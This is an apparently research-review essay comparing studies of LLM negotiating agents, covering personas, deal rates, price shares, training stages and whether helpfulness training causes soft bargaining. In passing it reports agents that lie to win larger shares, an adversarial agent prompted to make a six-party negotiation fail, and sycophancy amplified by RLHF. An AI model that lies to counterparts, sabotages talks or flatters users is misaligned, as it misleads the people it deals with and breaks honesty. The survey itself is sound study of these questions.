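None of this measures money, and a model can lose its role without conceding. In one car sale, the dealer asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer, now talking like a salesman, offered to "include the backup camera for you" and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer agreed, which saved the customer $1,000.

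A negotiator can also stay in role and still accept a worse deal. Shekkizhar and colleagues present one Claude Sonnet 4 customer as a model of staying in role. It objected to a $170 room, asked for a lower price or free breakfast, and accepted $175 with breakfast. The preferences they print for a hotel customer give breakfast 3 points and subtract 1 point for every dollar paid. If this customer had the same preferences, it paid $5 more for a breakfast worth $3 to it.

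## Agents that hold out, and what it costs them

Some agents with tough instructions do hold out, and some hold out so long that they lose more in failed deals than they could have gained on price. The disagreeable buyers in the refund dispute kept demanding nearly all their money back and never reached an agreement. A principal can tell whether an agent was firm or merely stubborn only by weighing the prices it got against the deals it lost.

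### How many deals a better price is worth

When an impasse is worth nothing, we can use surplus efficiency (the deal rate multiplied by the share in completed deals) to calculate how many deals an agent can lose before bargaining harder leaves it worse off. If an agent closes 90% of possible deals at a share of 40%, a tougher persona that raises its share to 60% is an improvement as long as the agent still closes more than 60% of them.

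The best bargaining style usually involves losing some deals. Suppose a buyer with a maximum of $100 can make only one offer, to a seller whose minimum is equally likely to be anything from $60 to $100. The best offer is $80, which succeeds half the time and gains $20, for an average gain of $10. An offer of $90 succeeds 75% of the time but gains only $10, and an offer of $70 gains $30 but succeeds only 25% of the time, so each averages $7.50. To be sure of a deal, the buyer would have to offer $100 and would gain nothing.

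A buyer with a good alternative loses less if talks fail, so it can bargain harder. If the same buyer could get the item elsewhere for $90, it would still gain $10 after an impasse, and its best offer would fall to $75. A buyer with several rounds can also start low and raise its offer, so it doesn't have to risk as many failures.

### Disagreeable agents that would not accept

*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* examines how one hostile personality affects writing code in a team, developing research ideas in a team, and haggling over consumer products. The prompt described each agent as very unkind, uncooperative, selfish, distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic.

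In the team tasks, the researchers measured what share of the conversation was questions, objections and suggestions rather than acceptance of a colleague's contribution. For GPT-4o, the hostile personality raised that share from 44% to 93% in the coding task. Only one of the four models, Grok-3, completed significantly fewer project milestones in that task. In the research task, GPT-4o's milestones fell from 10.5 to 3.5. Grok-3 and DeepSeek V3.1 also did much worse, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not.

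The researchers think this happens because code has to satisfy strict rules, however rudely its writers talk to each other, and free prose doesn't. That does not explain the haggling results, because those agents made and accepted offers through fixed commands. In haggling, the personality seems to have affected whether the agents accepted an offer. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

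| Model | No personality | Agreeable | Disagreeable | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% | 7% |

The neutral wording described an agent that was direct, candid, independent-minded and sceptical of consensus, and that preferred efficiency to diplomacy. It contained no hostile adjectives, and a principal might well write such a prompt, but it cut the number of deals by more than half.

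The disagreeable agents still negotiated to some extent. Disagreeable Claude agents moved from their opening offer in 36% of runs, whereas Claude agents told to keep making proposals but never accept one did not move in any run.

The study doesn't report prices, but no price could have made up for how rarely GPT-4o's disagreeable agents reached a deal. With a deal rate of 1%, an agent that captured the whole surplus in each deal would win only 1% of what was available. An agent with a deal rate of 37% would beat that by taking just 3% of the surplus in each deal. However, the main experiments gave all the agents in a team the same personality, so disagreeable buyers presumably faced disagreeable sellers. A single tough agent might close more deals with an ordinary counterpart.

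In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, Noh and Chang (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo ten personalities and paired them in games where both sides got nothing if they hadn't reached a deal within six rounds. When the agents divided $100 and reached a deal, disagreeable agents facing agreeable opponents got $67 if they made the first offer and $59 if they responded to it. But disagreeable agents also had one of the highest rates of failing to reach a deal, and the more accommodating personalities earned more overall.

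In a second game, the agents divided apples, bananas and crepes, which they valued differently. Of 500 such games, 130 reached the last round. In 64 of those, or 49.2%, an agent turned down the final offer and left with nothing, when any positive amount would have been better. This figure is easy to misread. It covers all ten personalities, and only games in which five rounds had already failed. (It also conflicts slightly with the agreement rate of 89% that Noh and Chang report, which leaves room for only 55 failures in total.)

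### One greedy party among six

In a two-party negotiation, either side can block a deal. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) uses a six-party game, adapted from a classroom exercise, about a proposed sports park in a harbour. A developer called SportCo leads the talks. The Department of Tourism may lend it money, and the other parties are an environmental league, a labour union, the mayor and a group of other cities. The six parties have to settle five issues, such as the size of the loan, by choosing one of three to five options for each, which makes 720 possible deals.

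Each party has a private score sheet with a maximum of 100 points and a minimum it needs to accept a deal. The Environmental League cares about only two issues. It gets 55 points if the project improves the local ecology, 25 if the ecology stays the same, and none if the project damages it. It gets 45 points if SportCo builds on land, 22 if it builds on a mixture of land and water, and none if it builds on water. The League's minimum is 50, so it can't accept the middle option on both issues, which would give it 47.

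A deal passes if at least five parties get their minimum, and these must include SportCo and the Department of Tourism, which have vetoes. Only 55 of the 720 possible deals pass, and 12 satisfy everyone. After 24 turns in all, SportCo makes the final proposal.

Ordinary agents in this game are told to compromise, aim for a balanced deal, and prefer any deal above their minimum to no deal. Greedy agents are told to maximize their own score, give little weight to what others want, and compromise only on the issues that matter least to them, but not to ruin the deal. An adversarial agent gets 150 points if the talks fail, more than it could get from any deal. Its prompt suggests isolating one party by pushing for deals that party will oppose, and a "targeted" version specifies which party to isolate.

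GPT-4 agents turned these general instructions into suitable proposals. When told to be greedy, the League proposed deals that gave it more points than the deals it proposed when told to compromise, although the prompt never specified which deals to propose. GPT-3.5 failed to do this when it played the adversary.

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiment with two other models. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a passing deal.

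| Instructions | GPT-4 (original) | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compromising | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| Greedy lead party (SportCo) | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| Greedy League | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| Two greedy parties that favour the project | 65% | 95% | 75% |
| All greedy | 26% | 50% | 15% |
| Adversarial League, no named target | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| Adversarial League, named target | 58% | 70% | 85% |

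All three models reached fewer deals when the lead party was greedy. The reproduction used 20 games per setting, so GPT-4o mini's drop from 55% to 45% is a difference of two games. The drops for the other two models are much larger.

Greed was probably a poor strategy for SportCo in the original experiment. SportCo's minimum is 55 points, which is also what it gets if the talks fail. Greed cut GPT-4's success rate to a third, so each successful deal would have had to give SportCo three times as much above its minimum to make up for the failures. The most it can get above that minimum is 45 points, leaving aside a small bonus for unanimity. Greed therefore could not have improved SportCo's result if the deals it reached by compromising already gave it more than 15 points above its minimum.

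SportCo's demands may not account for the whole drop. The greedy prompt also leaves out an instruction that ordinary agents get, to think about what the others may prefer before proposing anything. When Abdelnabi and colleagues removed that instruction from GPT-4 agents that were all compromising, success fell from 81% to 60%.

The reproduction gave a different result for the League, which has no veto. The League's greed lowered the success rate with GPT-4 but raised it from 55% to 80% with GPT-4o mini. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other parties may have reacted by conceding earlier. In the last round, the greedy League's score was 12.9 points above the group's with GPT-4o mini and 24.9 points above it with Qwen. Greed may therefore benefit a party that others can outvote, because the others do most of the compromising.

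When one agent is greedy, the others sometimes compromise too much. In one game that Abdelnabi and colleagues published, a compromising agent, SportCo, faced a greedy one. SportCo calculated that a deal was worth 49 points to it and noted that its minimum was 55. It proposed the deal anyway, and two sentences later referred to "my minimum acceptable score of 49".

The original scoring program would also have counted 49 as enough. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that it lowered SportCo's minimum by 10 points in every game and used an earlier proposal when SportCo's final one was invalid. Both errors can inflate success rates, so the GPT-4 figures are probably somewhat too high. The reproduction avoids both errors, so its percentages are hard to compare directly with the original ones.

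### Opening high and coming down

Agents can hold out for a better price without losing deals. Bergemann and colleagues had five models from 2025 negotiate with one another and with themselves, as both buyer and seller, over the same 600 products. A deal was possible for 400 of them. Every agent had the same prompt, so the 15,000 negotiations compare models rather than personas.

The table covers the products for which a deal was possible. "Won" is the deal rate multiplied by the share. The deal rates for DeepSeek-V3 follow from its other two figures.

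| Model | Buyer: deals | Share | Won | Seller: deals | Share | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 98.0% | 47.2% | 46.3% | 95.6% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 44.9% | 43.4% | 91.7% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 35.1% | 33.1% | 92% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 34.1% | 32.1% | 95.2% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4% | 24.3% | 21.0% | 94.9% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

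In both roles, o3 got the largest share and closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up 55% of its remaining margin per round. With a minimum of $100, it would ask for $304, then $192, then $141. A seller with the same minimum that opened at $200 and gave up half its margin each round would ask for $150 and then $125. After its first concession, o3 would still be asking for almost as much as the other seller's opening price.

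Among the buyers, o3 conceded most slowly and Gemini 2.5 Flash fastest. Gemini 2.5 Flash finished with the smallest share and, despite its concessions, the fewest deals, since it also tended to walk away early. As a seller, though, it closed nearly 95% of its deals.

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost some deals by being firm. It was the slowest seller to concede and had the lowest deal rate in that role, 91.7%. But at that rate it needed a share of only 60% to match GPT-4.1's overall result, and it got 72.6%.

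These comparisons show that a model can achieve both a high share and a high deal rate. They don't prove that the opening price caused o3's success, because the five models differ in many ways.

Some sellers facing tough buyers also accepted deals they should have refused. When no price could satisfy both sides' limits, GPT-4.1 sellers facing o3 still made a deal in 11.5% of negotiations, nearly always by selling below their own minimum. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%.

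Firmness can lose so many deals that better prices don't make up for them, as happened with a smaller model, Qwen3 14B. Bergemann and colleagues trained it to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. Before the training, as a seller against GPT-4.1, it closed 97.3% of possible deals and took 39.4% of the surplus in those deals, or about 38% of all the surplus available. Afterwards it held out for better prices and closed only 49.3%. To match its earlier total, it needed 78% of the surplus in the deals it closed, but the trained sellers' shares reached at most 68% in any price bracket. Further training by reinforcement learning restored the deals but lost the better prices.

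### GPT-5 against business students

People may react differently to a firm agent than language models do. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 negotiate with students at the end of an MBA negotiation course at an elite American business school. In one exercise, GPT-5 tried to buy a property from a student, and they negotiated only the price. GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the surplus over 68 negotiations. It rarely drove students away, since 92% of all sessions in this exercise ended in a deal.

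In the second exercise, the students negotiated a job offer with several terms, right after receiving coaching on that kind of negotiation. They took 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 had no tough persona in either exercise. In the job negotiation and about half of the property sales, extra software tracked the talks and planned each round for it. The software made no significant difference to GPT-5's share in the property sales.

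GPT-5 was the only model that negotiated against the students. Zhu and colleagues compared the others with people indirectly, by having two copies of a model negotiate a job offer and measuring the total gain they created for both sides. Pairs of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 created more than pairs of students did, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4.1 created less. This measure tests how well a pair finds good trades rather than how well an agent holds out, since a pair could score very well even if one agent gave the other nearly all the gain.

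Toughness may also do harm that doesn't show up in a single negotiation. When different models played each other, Zhu and colleagues had another model rate each agent's reputation and count its lies. An agent with a better reputation than its opponent tended to get a smaller share, by 1.8 percentage points for a difference of one standard deviation, while an agent that lied more tended to get a larger one, by 1.9 points. A principal who buys from the same supplier every month might not want a larger share if it comes with more lying and a worse reputation.

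### Warm prompts and dominant prompts

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote the agents' instructions. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote the instructions instead. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other agent over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

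GPT-4.5 rated how strongly each prompt emphasized warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's position. Warmer agents closed more deals in every kind of negotiation. In the lease and job negotiations, where sides could trade concessions on different issues, warmer agents also earned more overall. But in the deals they completed, they claimed less for themselves, while dominant agents claimed more.

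Vaccaro and colleagues treated warmth and dominance as separate traits and estimated the effect of each while holding the other constant, so a prompt could combine a friendly tone with a firm position on price. But the participants chose what to write, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have given better bargaining advice.

The advantage of warmth may also depend on the model. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini walked away from nearly half its possible deals, so it could have nearly doubled its winnings by closing the rest for the same share. Claude Opus 4.6 closed almost every deal, so any sizeable gain would have had to come from better prices.

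## Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models compared

The same persona can help one model negotiate and hinder another. But models from different companies differ in size, age and training text, so comparing them doesn't show which stage of training makes an agent firm or soft.

### What a clean test would need

A clean test would compare the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of one model, saved at successive stages of its training. Each version would play the same tough persona against the same counterpart, preferably a program with fixed rules. The researchers would record every offer as well as the final price.

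Each copy would also need to bargain without the persona, because a test that always used it couldn't show how much it changes each model's bargaining. Suppose the base model wins 45% of the bargaining range without the persona and 47% with it, while the instruction-tuned model wins 25% without it and 40% with it. The instruction-tuned model would be the softer bargainer in both cases, but the persona would raise its share by 15 percentage points, compared with 2 for the base model.

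No published study appears to have run such a test. One obstacle is that researchers would have to write the persona into a document for the base model to continue, and small details of that document matter a great deal. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found that base models put about 90% of their probability on valid choices when prompts ended with an unfinished data record that needed a decision filled in, but below 10% when prompts ended with "Answer:". Outsiders also lack access to the base versions of closed models, so the test could cover only open ones.

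Two studies, one by Bergemann and colleagues and one by Hua and colleagues, each compared a model before and after training it to negotiate. In both, the earlier version, which they call "base", had already been trained as an assistant. Bergemann and colleagues' "base" model is Qwen3-14B, which Shapira and colleagues list as the instruction-tuned counterpart of Qwen3-14B-Base.

Negotiation training can change how an assistant bargains. In one sale with a list price of $275, Hua and colleagues' starting model opened at its target of $209 and paid the full $275. After training, the model was more willing to hold a good position and reject a poor offer. But such changes may not last. After two stages of training, Bergemann and colleagues' models were within about 2 percentage points of where they had started on most measures. We can't tell from either result how a true base model would have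 bargained.

### Predicting people's choices

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 true base models with their instruction-tuned versions, but they tested how well the models predict people's choices, not how the models themselves bargain.

The test used 10,050 decisions that people had made while playing against language models, mostly without knowing that their opponents were models. In one game, the players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that could lose value each round. In another, they negotiated the price of an item. The remaining games involved persuading a buyer and repeatedly choosing between two actions.

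For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the conversation up to that point. They then recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice, such as "accept" or "reject", without having it write anything. They counted a model as the better of its pair if its probabilities correlated more strongly with people's actual choices. The table gives the number of pairs in which the base model was better, followed by the number in which the instruction-tuned model was.

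| Game | Human decisions | All rounds | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing money | 1,788 | 75–4 | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Negotiating a price | 1,182 | 25–1 | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Persuading a buyer | 3,180 | 32–4 | 23–30 | 31–8 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 3,900 | 81–13 | – | – |
| Total | 10,050 | 213–22 | – | – |

Base models predicted people better than their paired models did, winning almost ten comparisons for every one they lost. That count covers only 235 of the 480 possible comparisons, because the researchers excluded pairs in which either model put too little probability on valid choices or neither predicted people at least moderately well. With every pair included, base models still won 380 to 100.

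The result reversed in the first round, before the players had any history together, and the instruction-tuned models led in all three games. Chance does not easily explain their lead in dividing money, but it could explain their leads in the other two games. They also did better on one-off games, by 57 pairs to 14, and on choices between lotteries, by 62 to 28. Shapira and colleagues conclude that later training moves a model's predictions towards how people ought to behave. That helps when people do behave that way, but not once they start to retaliate or return favours.

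None of this shows which kind of model concedes more, partly because correlation doesn't measure how often a model accepts overall. Suppose people accept the first two of four offers and refuse the others. One model gives the four offers acceptance probabilities of 90%, 90%, 70% and 70%, and another gives them 30%, 30%, 10% and 10%. Both correlate perfectly with people's choices, but the first would accept far more often. The test also covered only choices between fixed options, such as accepting or rejecting, so it didn't measure the size of counter-offers.

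Shapira and colleagues repeated the two bargaining games with a "selfish" instruction that told the model to maximize personal gain. Base models still won at predicting people's choices, by 100 to 6, compared with 101 to 5 under the standard prompt. But those people had received no such instruction, so a model that followed it faithfully could easily have predicted them worse. The result therefore doesn't show that base models are better at playing a selfish negotiator.

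*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) also finds that base models predict people's behaviour better than post-trained ones do, based on a collection of behavioural experiments called Psych-201. An agent that misjudges how people react to a refusal might well concede when it doesn't need to, but neither study tested whether models that were worse at predicting people also negotiated worse prices.

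### Cooperation before and after assistant training

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting earns a player more whatever the other player does.

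Each model was instructed to maximize its own total over many rounds. Over 50 rounds against a copy of itself, Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B cooperated about 2% of the time when it had to answer in one word. Three larger instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 70B and two Qwen models, cooperated every time.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens to see where the choice came from. A language model computes its next word in a series of layers, and the logit lens estimates which word it would choose if it stopped after a given layer. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, "Defect" was ahead for the first 24 of the 32 layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95%, and the final layer cut it to 39%. In the base version, "Cooperate" passed 60% by layer 13, peaked near 99% and stayed ahead to the end. They conclude that instruction tuning restrained a cooperative tendency that was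 already there.

The evidence for the base model is limited to this one internal comparison, which used an older set of prompts that the researchers have since replaced for their main results. They didn't have the base model play the game. The lens can also be a poor guide to play. In Llama 3 70B, it gave "Cooperate" a final probability of 82%, but when that model reasoned before choosing, it defected almost every time. (The paper describes this as full cooperation in one passage, which contradicts its own scoring.)

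The tendency also depended on the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect", which a buyer deciding between $70 and $80 does not see. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos relabelled the choices "Circle" and "Square", the three larger models' cooperation fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%.

Cooperating in this game also differs from conceding in a price negotiation. Both players do better when they both cooperate than when they both defect, whereas when a seller lowers the price, the buyer gains exactly what the seller loses. Continuing to cooperate with a player who always defects would be more like conceding too readily, but when the larger models faced Llama 3 8B, which defected, they soon defected too.

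In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of each of seven open model families: the base model, a version trained to imitate example replies, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds in seven games that set private gain against the common good. They also tested single decisions with no past or future rounds.

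The table covers five of the games. The first three columns of figures give the average cooperation rate in repeated play when models could see up to 40 past rounds, calculated from the published rates at four payoff levels. The last two show how much the later training changed the rate after imitation training, in percentage points.

| Game | Base | After imitation | After later training | Later training's effect, single decision | Later training's effect, repeated play |
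|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 58% | 38% | 37% | +8.6 | −0.8 |
| Sparing a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% | +3.5 | −7.1 |
| Paying to benefit others | 54% | 14% | 10% | −1.7 | −4.2 |
| Volunteering for the group | 76% | 47% | 40% | +2.7 | −7.3 |
| Joining a group project | 87% | 76% | 78% | +1.9 | +1.6 |

On average across the seven model families, later training raised cooperation in four of the five games when the model made a single decision, but lowered it in four of the five in repeated play. The effect differed greatly between families. The volunteering game was the only one in which the effect was less favourable to cooperation in repeated play than in a single decision for every family.

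The gap between the base models and both trained versions is much larger. But base models may cooperate partly because they fail to process the payoffs. In the third game, their cooperation rate stayed between 53% and 54% even as the benefit to others fell from 2.4 times the donor's cost to 1.1 times. Random choice can't fully explain this cooperation, though, since they joined the group project 87% of the time. The trained versions also chose the more cooperative option in one game that the table omits, in which players claim sums of money and the lower claimant earns a bonus.

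When models could see 40 past rounds instead of two, cooperation fell by about 8 percentage points after imitation training and 11 after later training, compared with 1 for the base models. Liu, Du and colleagues suggest that a model may withdraw cooperation after its partner defects and then be slow to restore it. Such a negotiator would be more likely to hold its position after a refusal than to concede, but these games involved neither prices nor tough personas. Both studies still complicate the theory that assistant training makes agents more accommodating.

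### Reasoning and the size of the pie

Reasoning is easier to test, because researchers can often switch it on and off in the same model. The TERMS-Bench scores can't isolate its effect, since all the leading models ran at their highest reasoning setting. *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) compared models with reasoning on and off in English, German and Italian, with two copies of a model playing together.

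The models played three games. In Deal or No Deal, the players divide items that they value differently. In Clean Up, each player sees only its own grid of objects, and the two have to make their grids match. In Air Balloon Survival, they agree on what to keep aboard a sinking balloon. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine how often a pair completes the game under the rules with the quality of the result. The table gives averages over all games and languages.

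| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 | +31.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.4 | 90.5 | +29.1 |
| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 | +24.0 |
| Qwen-3 80B | 19.0 | 75.0 | +56.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B (Nvidia) | 10.8 | 15.2 | +4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.7 | 15.1 | −20.6 |

With reasoning on, GPT-5 improved its score by about half, at almost four times the cost. It gained 37.0 points in German, 32.7 in English and 24.6 in Italian. Llama got worse, but its "on" version is a separate model that DeepSeek made by training Llama on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen comparison also uses two separately trained versions.

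Hakimov and colleagues found that the open models reasoned almost entirely in English even when negotiating in German or Italian, while Claude mostly reasoned in the language of the game. Some models' reasoning was also repetitive. About 60% of Qwen-3's traces repeated the same thought or action at least three times, which helps explain why it produced roughly four times as much text as most of the others.

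These scores measure how well the pair did together, not which side won more. Clean Up and half of the Deal or No Deal games are purely cooperative, and lopsided results score lower in Air Balloon Survival. In the other Deal or No Deal games, each player tries to maximize its own points, but an agreement gets full marks if neither player could gain without the other losing.

An example from Hakimov and colleagues shows how this could hide an over-concession. Two players divide a book, two hats and two balls. Player A values the book at 0, each hat at 1 and each ball at 4. Player B values the book at 6 and each hat or ball at 1. They agree that A gets both balls and a hat, for 9 points, and B gets the rest, for 7. If A had settled for a single ball, A would have had only 4 points and B 9. Both agreements get full marks, because in each, neither player could gain more without the other losing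 something.

Reasoning therefore helped most models follow the rules and find good trades. Testing whether it also helps an agent win a larger share for its principal requires a game with a price.

### More deals at about the same price

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 as a buyer with high reasoning and with no reasoning. In both settings it faced the same ordinary Qwen seller over the same 128 products, four times each. The prompt told the buyer to pay as little as possible, as in the cologne sale, but did not give it a tough persona.

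The buyer's reward was 0.402 with reasoning and 0.354 without it. This score also reflects impasses and offers over the budget, so it can rise even if prices don't improve. With reasoning, the rate of deals rose from 84.4% to 91.8%, but the buyer's average share in completed deals rose only from 42.9% to 43.8%. On a range of $60 to $100, that increase in share saves the buyer about 38 cents.

If the buyer without reasoning had kept its 42.9% share but closed 91.8% of its deals and never exceeded its budget, its reward would have been about 0.393. Those two changes therefore account for roughly four fifths of the improvement, and better prices account for the rest. The published margins of error suggest that chance could easily explain the entire difference in share, but not the difference in deals.

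Closing more deals is worthwhile, but a buyer can do it by conceding more, so the extra deals don't show that it bargained harder. They might also have been difficult deals that closed at poor prices, which would lower the average and hide an improvement in the others. If the buyer had gained nothing from any of the extra deals, its share in the remaining ones would have been about 48%.

The pattern was similar when GPT-5.4 with high reasoning played the seller. The buyer closed 91.4% of deals when it used reasoning and 84.8% when it didn't. Its share in completed deals, calculated from the rewards, was about 20% with reasoning and 19% without. This seller was clearly harder to beat than Qwen, but it was a different model, so the seller's reasoning may not be the cause.

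Liu and colleagues tested four other models in the same way. The table shows the models' results against the ordinary Qwen seller, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Buyer | Deals closed | Share in closed deals | Negotiations with an offer over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% → 91.8% | 42.9% → 43.8% | 0.8% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 85.9% → 91.8% | 32.9% → 32.7% | 1.6% → 0% |
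| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 78.1% → 77.5% | 40.3% → 34.9% | 0.4% → 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 58.4% → 67.0% | 12.7% → 17.2% | 9.8% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52.9% → 66.8% | 5.0% → 9.5% | 25.4% → 6.3% |

Reasoning made offers over the budget less common in all five models and raised the number of deals in four. Its effect on price was mixed. The two weakest bargainers won a larger but still small share, while gpt-oss-120b's share fell. DeepSeek's share appears flat, but its published reward with reasoning is possible only if that share was at least 35%, so it may have improved slightly. Reasoning seems to have prevented mistakes more reliably than it made buyers firm.

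Even with reasoning off, the prompt required every buyer to write a short thought before each offer, so the comparison shows the effect of long reasoning relative to brief reasoning rather than no reasoning.

The only tough persona in any of these comparisons was in a test of prediction.

| Comparison | What it measured | Result | Tough persona? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues: base and instruction-tuned models | Prediction of people's choices | Base better in 213 comparisons, instruction-tuned in 22 | In one variant, "selfish": base better by 100 to 6 |
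| Lekeas and Stamatopoulos: base and instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B | Probability of "Cooperate" inside the model | Higher in the base model | No, but a goal of maximizing its own payoff |
| Liu, Du and colleagues: three stages of training | Cooperation between copies of a model | Later training mostly raised it in single decisions and lowered it in repeated play | No |
| Hakimov and colleagues: reasoning off and on | Rule-following and quality of the joint result | Better in five of six models | No |
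| Liu and colleagues: GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and on | Deals closed and share won as a buyer | Deals rose from 84.4% to 91.8%, with almost the same share | No, but a goal of paying as little as possible |

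## Whether helpfulness training is the cause

Developers train assistants to be helpful, and a helpful assistant may make a soft negotiator. Anthropic suspects this of its own models, and other researchers have suggested it to explain agents that settle too early. The argument has four premises:

1. Assistant training rewards answers that agree with people.
2. The habit of agreeing carries over from the user to a counterpart.
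3. The habit outweighs a tough persona.
4. Without the training, the same model would concede less.

All four have to be true. A model might flatter its user, for example, and still bargain hard with everyone else.

### Rewards for agreement

The first premise has good support. Sharma and colleagues examined human preference judgements that Anthropic had collected for training. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes traded truthfulness for agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

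RLHF makes answers with high predicted scores more likely. In its idealised form, it multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive from this the change in how often a model agrees with a user's false belief:

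change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z.

Here p is the rate of agreement before training, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over answers that agree, m₀ is the average over answers that don't, and Z is the average over all answers. Suppose agreeing earns a score r of 1, correcting the user earns 0, and β is 1. Training then raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 73% in a model that agreed half the time, but only from 2% to about 5% in one that rarely agreed. A negotiator with no strong tendency in how it answers a refusal is more like the first model, so a mild preference among raters for accommodating replies could change its behavior a lot.

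If raters prefer corrections instead, m₁ is smaller than m₀, and the formula implies that training reduces agreement. In their experiments, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia found that scores favoured agreement for many prompts but not all, and that the direction of the gap predicted how the model would change.

Assistant training produces different amounts of sycophancy in different models. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) tested a Gemini model and a Claude model, both trained as assistants, on 437 scenarios designed to draw out sycophantic answers. The Gemini model gave such answers in 46.0% of cases and the Claude model in 9.6%.

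These studies also measure agreement about facts, but a seller's request for $60 is neither true nor false. The closest thing to a false belief in bargaining is a bluff, such as the cologne seller's claim that it couldn't go below $30.

### From the user to the counterpart

Some evidence for the second premise comes from debates, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and may then change their own. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) looked at cases where a model gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. The researchers suspected sycophancy towards other models, so they tried a prompt that rewarded being correct, but it did not appear to reduce the number of these switches. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites similar work, including a study in which debate lowered accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

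But debaters share a goal, and deferring to a colleague who may be right is often sensible. Negotiators know the other side wants something different, so they have much less reason to defer. The debating models may also have switched because they found a bad argument convincing, which would explain why a reward for correctness didn't help.

The way developers connect two agents may encourage models to carry the habit of complying with users into negotiation. Chat models learn from conversations in which one party is labelled "user", and they learn to do what that party asks. Sample code in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) passes each agent's messages to the other under that same label. The buyer's model therefore receives the seller's demand in the same form as a request from the person it serves. Researchers could easily test whether the label matters by delivering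 the same demand as a quoted document.

Their August 2026 study concerns Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent, a standard that lets agents delegate work and negotiate with each other. Neither checks whether the resulting deals are any good. Albayaydh and Zhao had pairs of agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. In the basic version, the first agent valued each unit of A at 2 points and each unit of B at 1, and the second agent's values were the reverse. The best division gives each agent all of the good it values more, so each scores 200 points.

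Two Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, each played 30 times under three conditions. In free conversation, their completed deals produced 75.3% and 76.1% of the greatest possible total, close to the 75% that splitting both goods evenly would produce. A fixed message format raised Llama 4 Scout's figure to 83.5% but hardly changed Llama 3.1's. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute the shortfall from the maximum partly to agents that conceded prematurely or settled on an even split because it "sounds fair", and they suggest sycophancy as a possible cause of both behaviors.

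The published figures can't show that either agent conceded too much. An even split gives each side 150 points, so both lose equally. If one agent gave up everything, the other would get 300 points, so the total is 75% of the maximum in both cases. The study doesn't report how many even splits or early concessions there were. In the free conversations, the agents were also told to find a division "you both find acceptable", which an even split satisfies.

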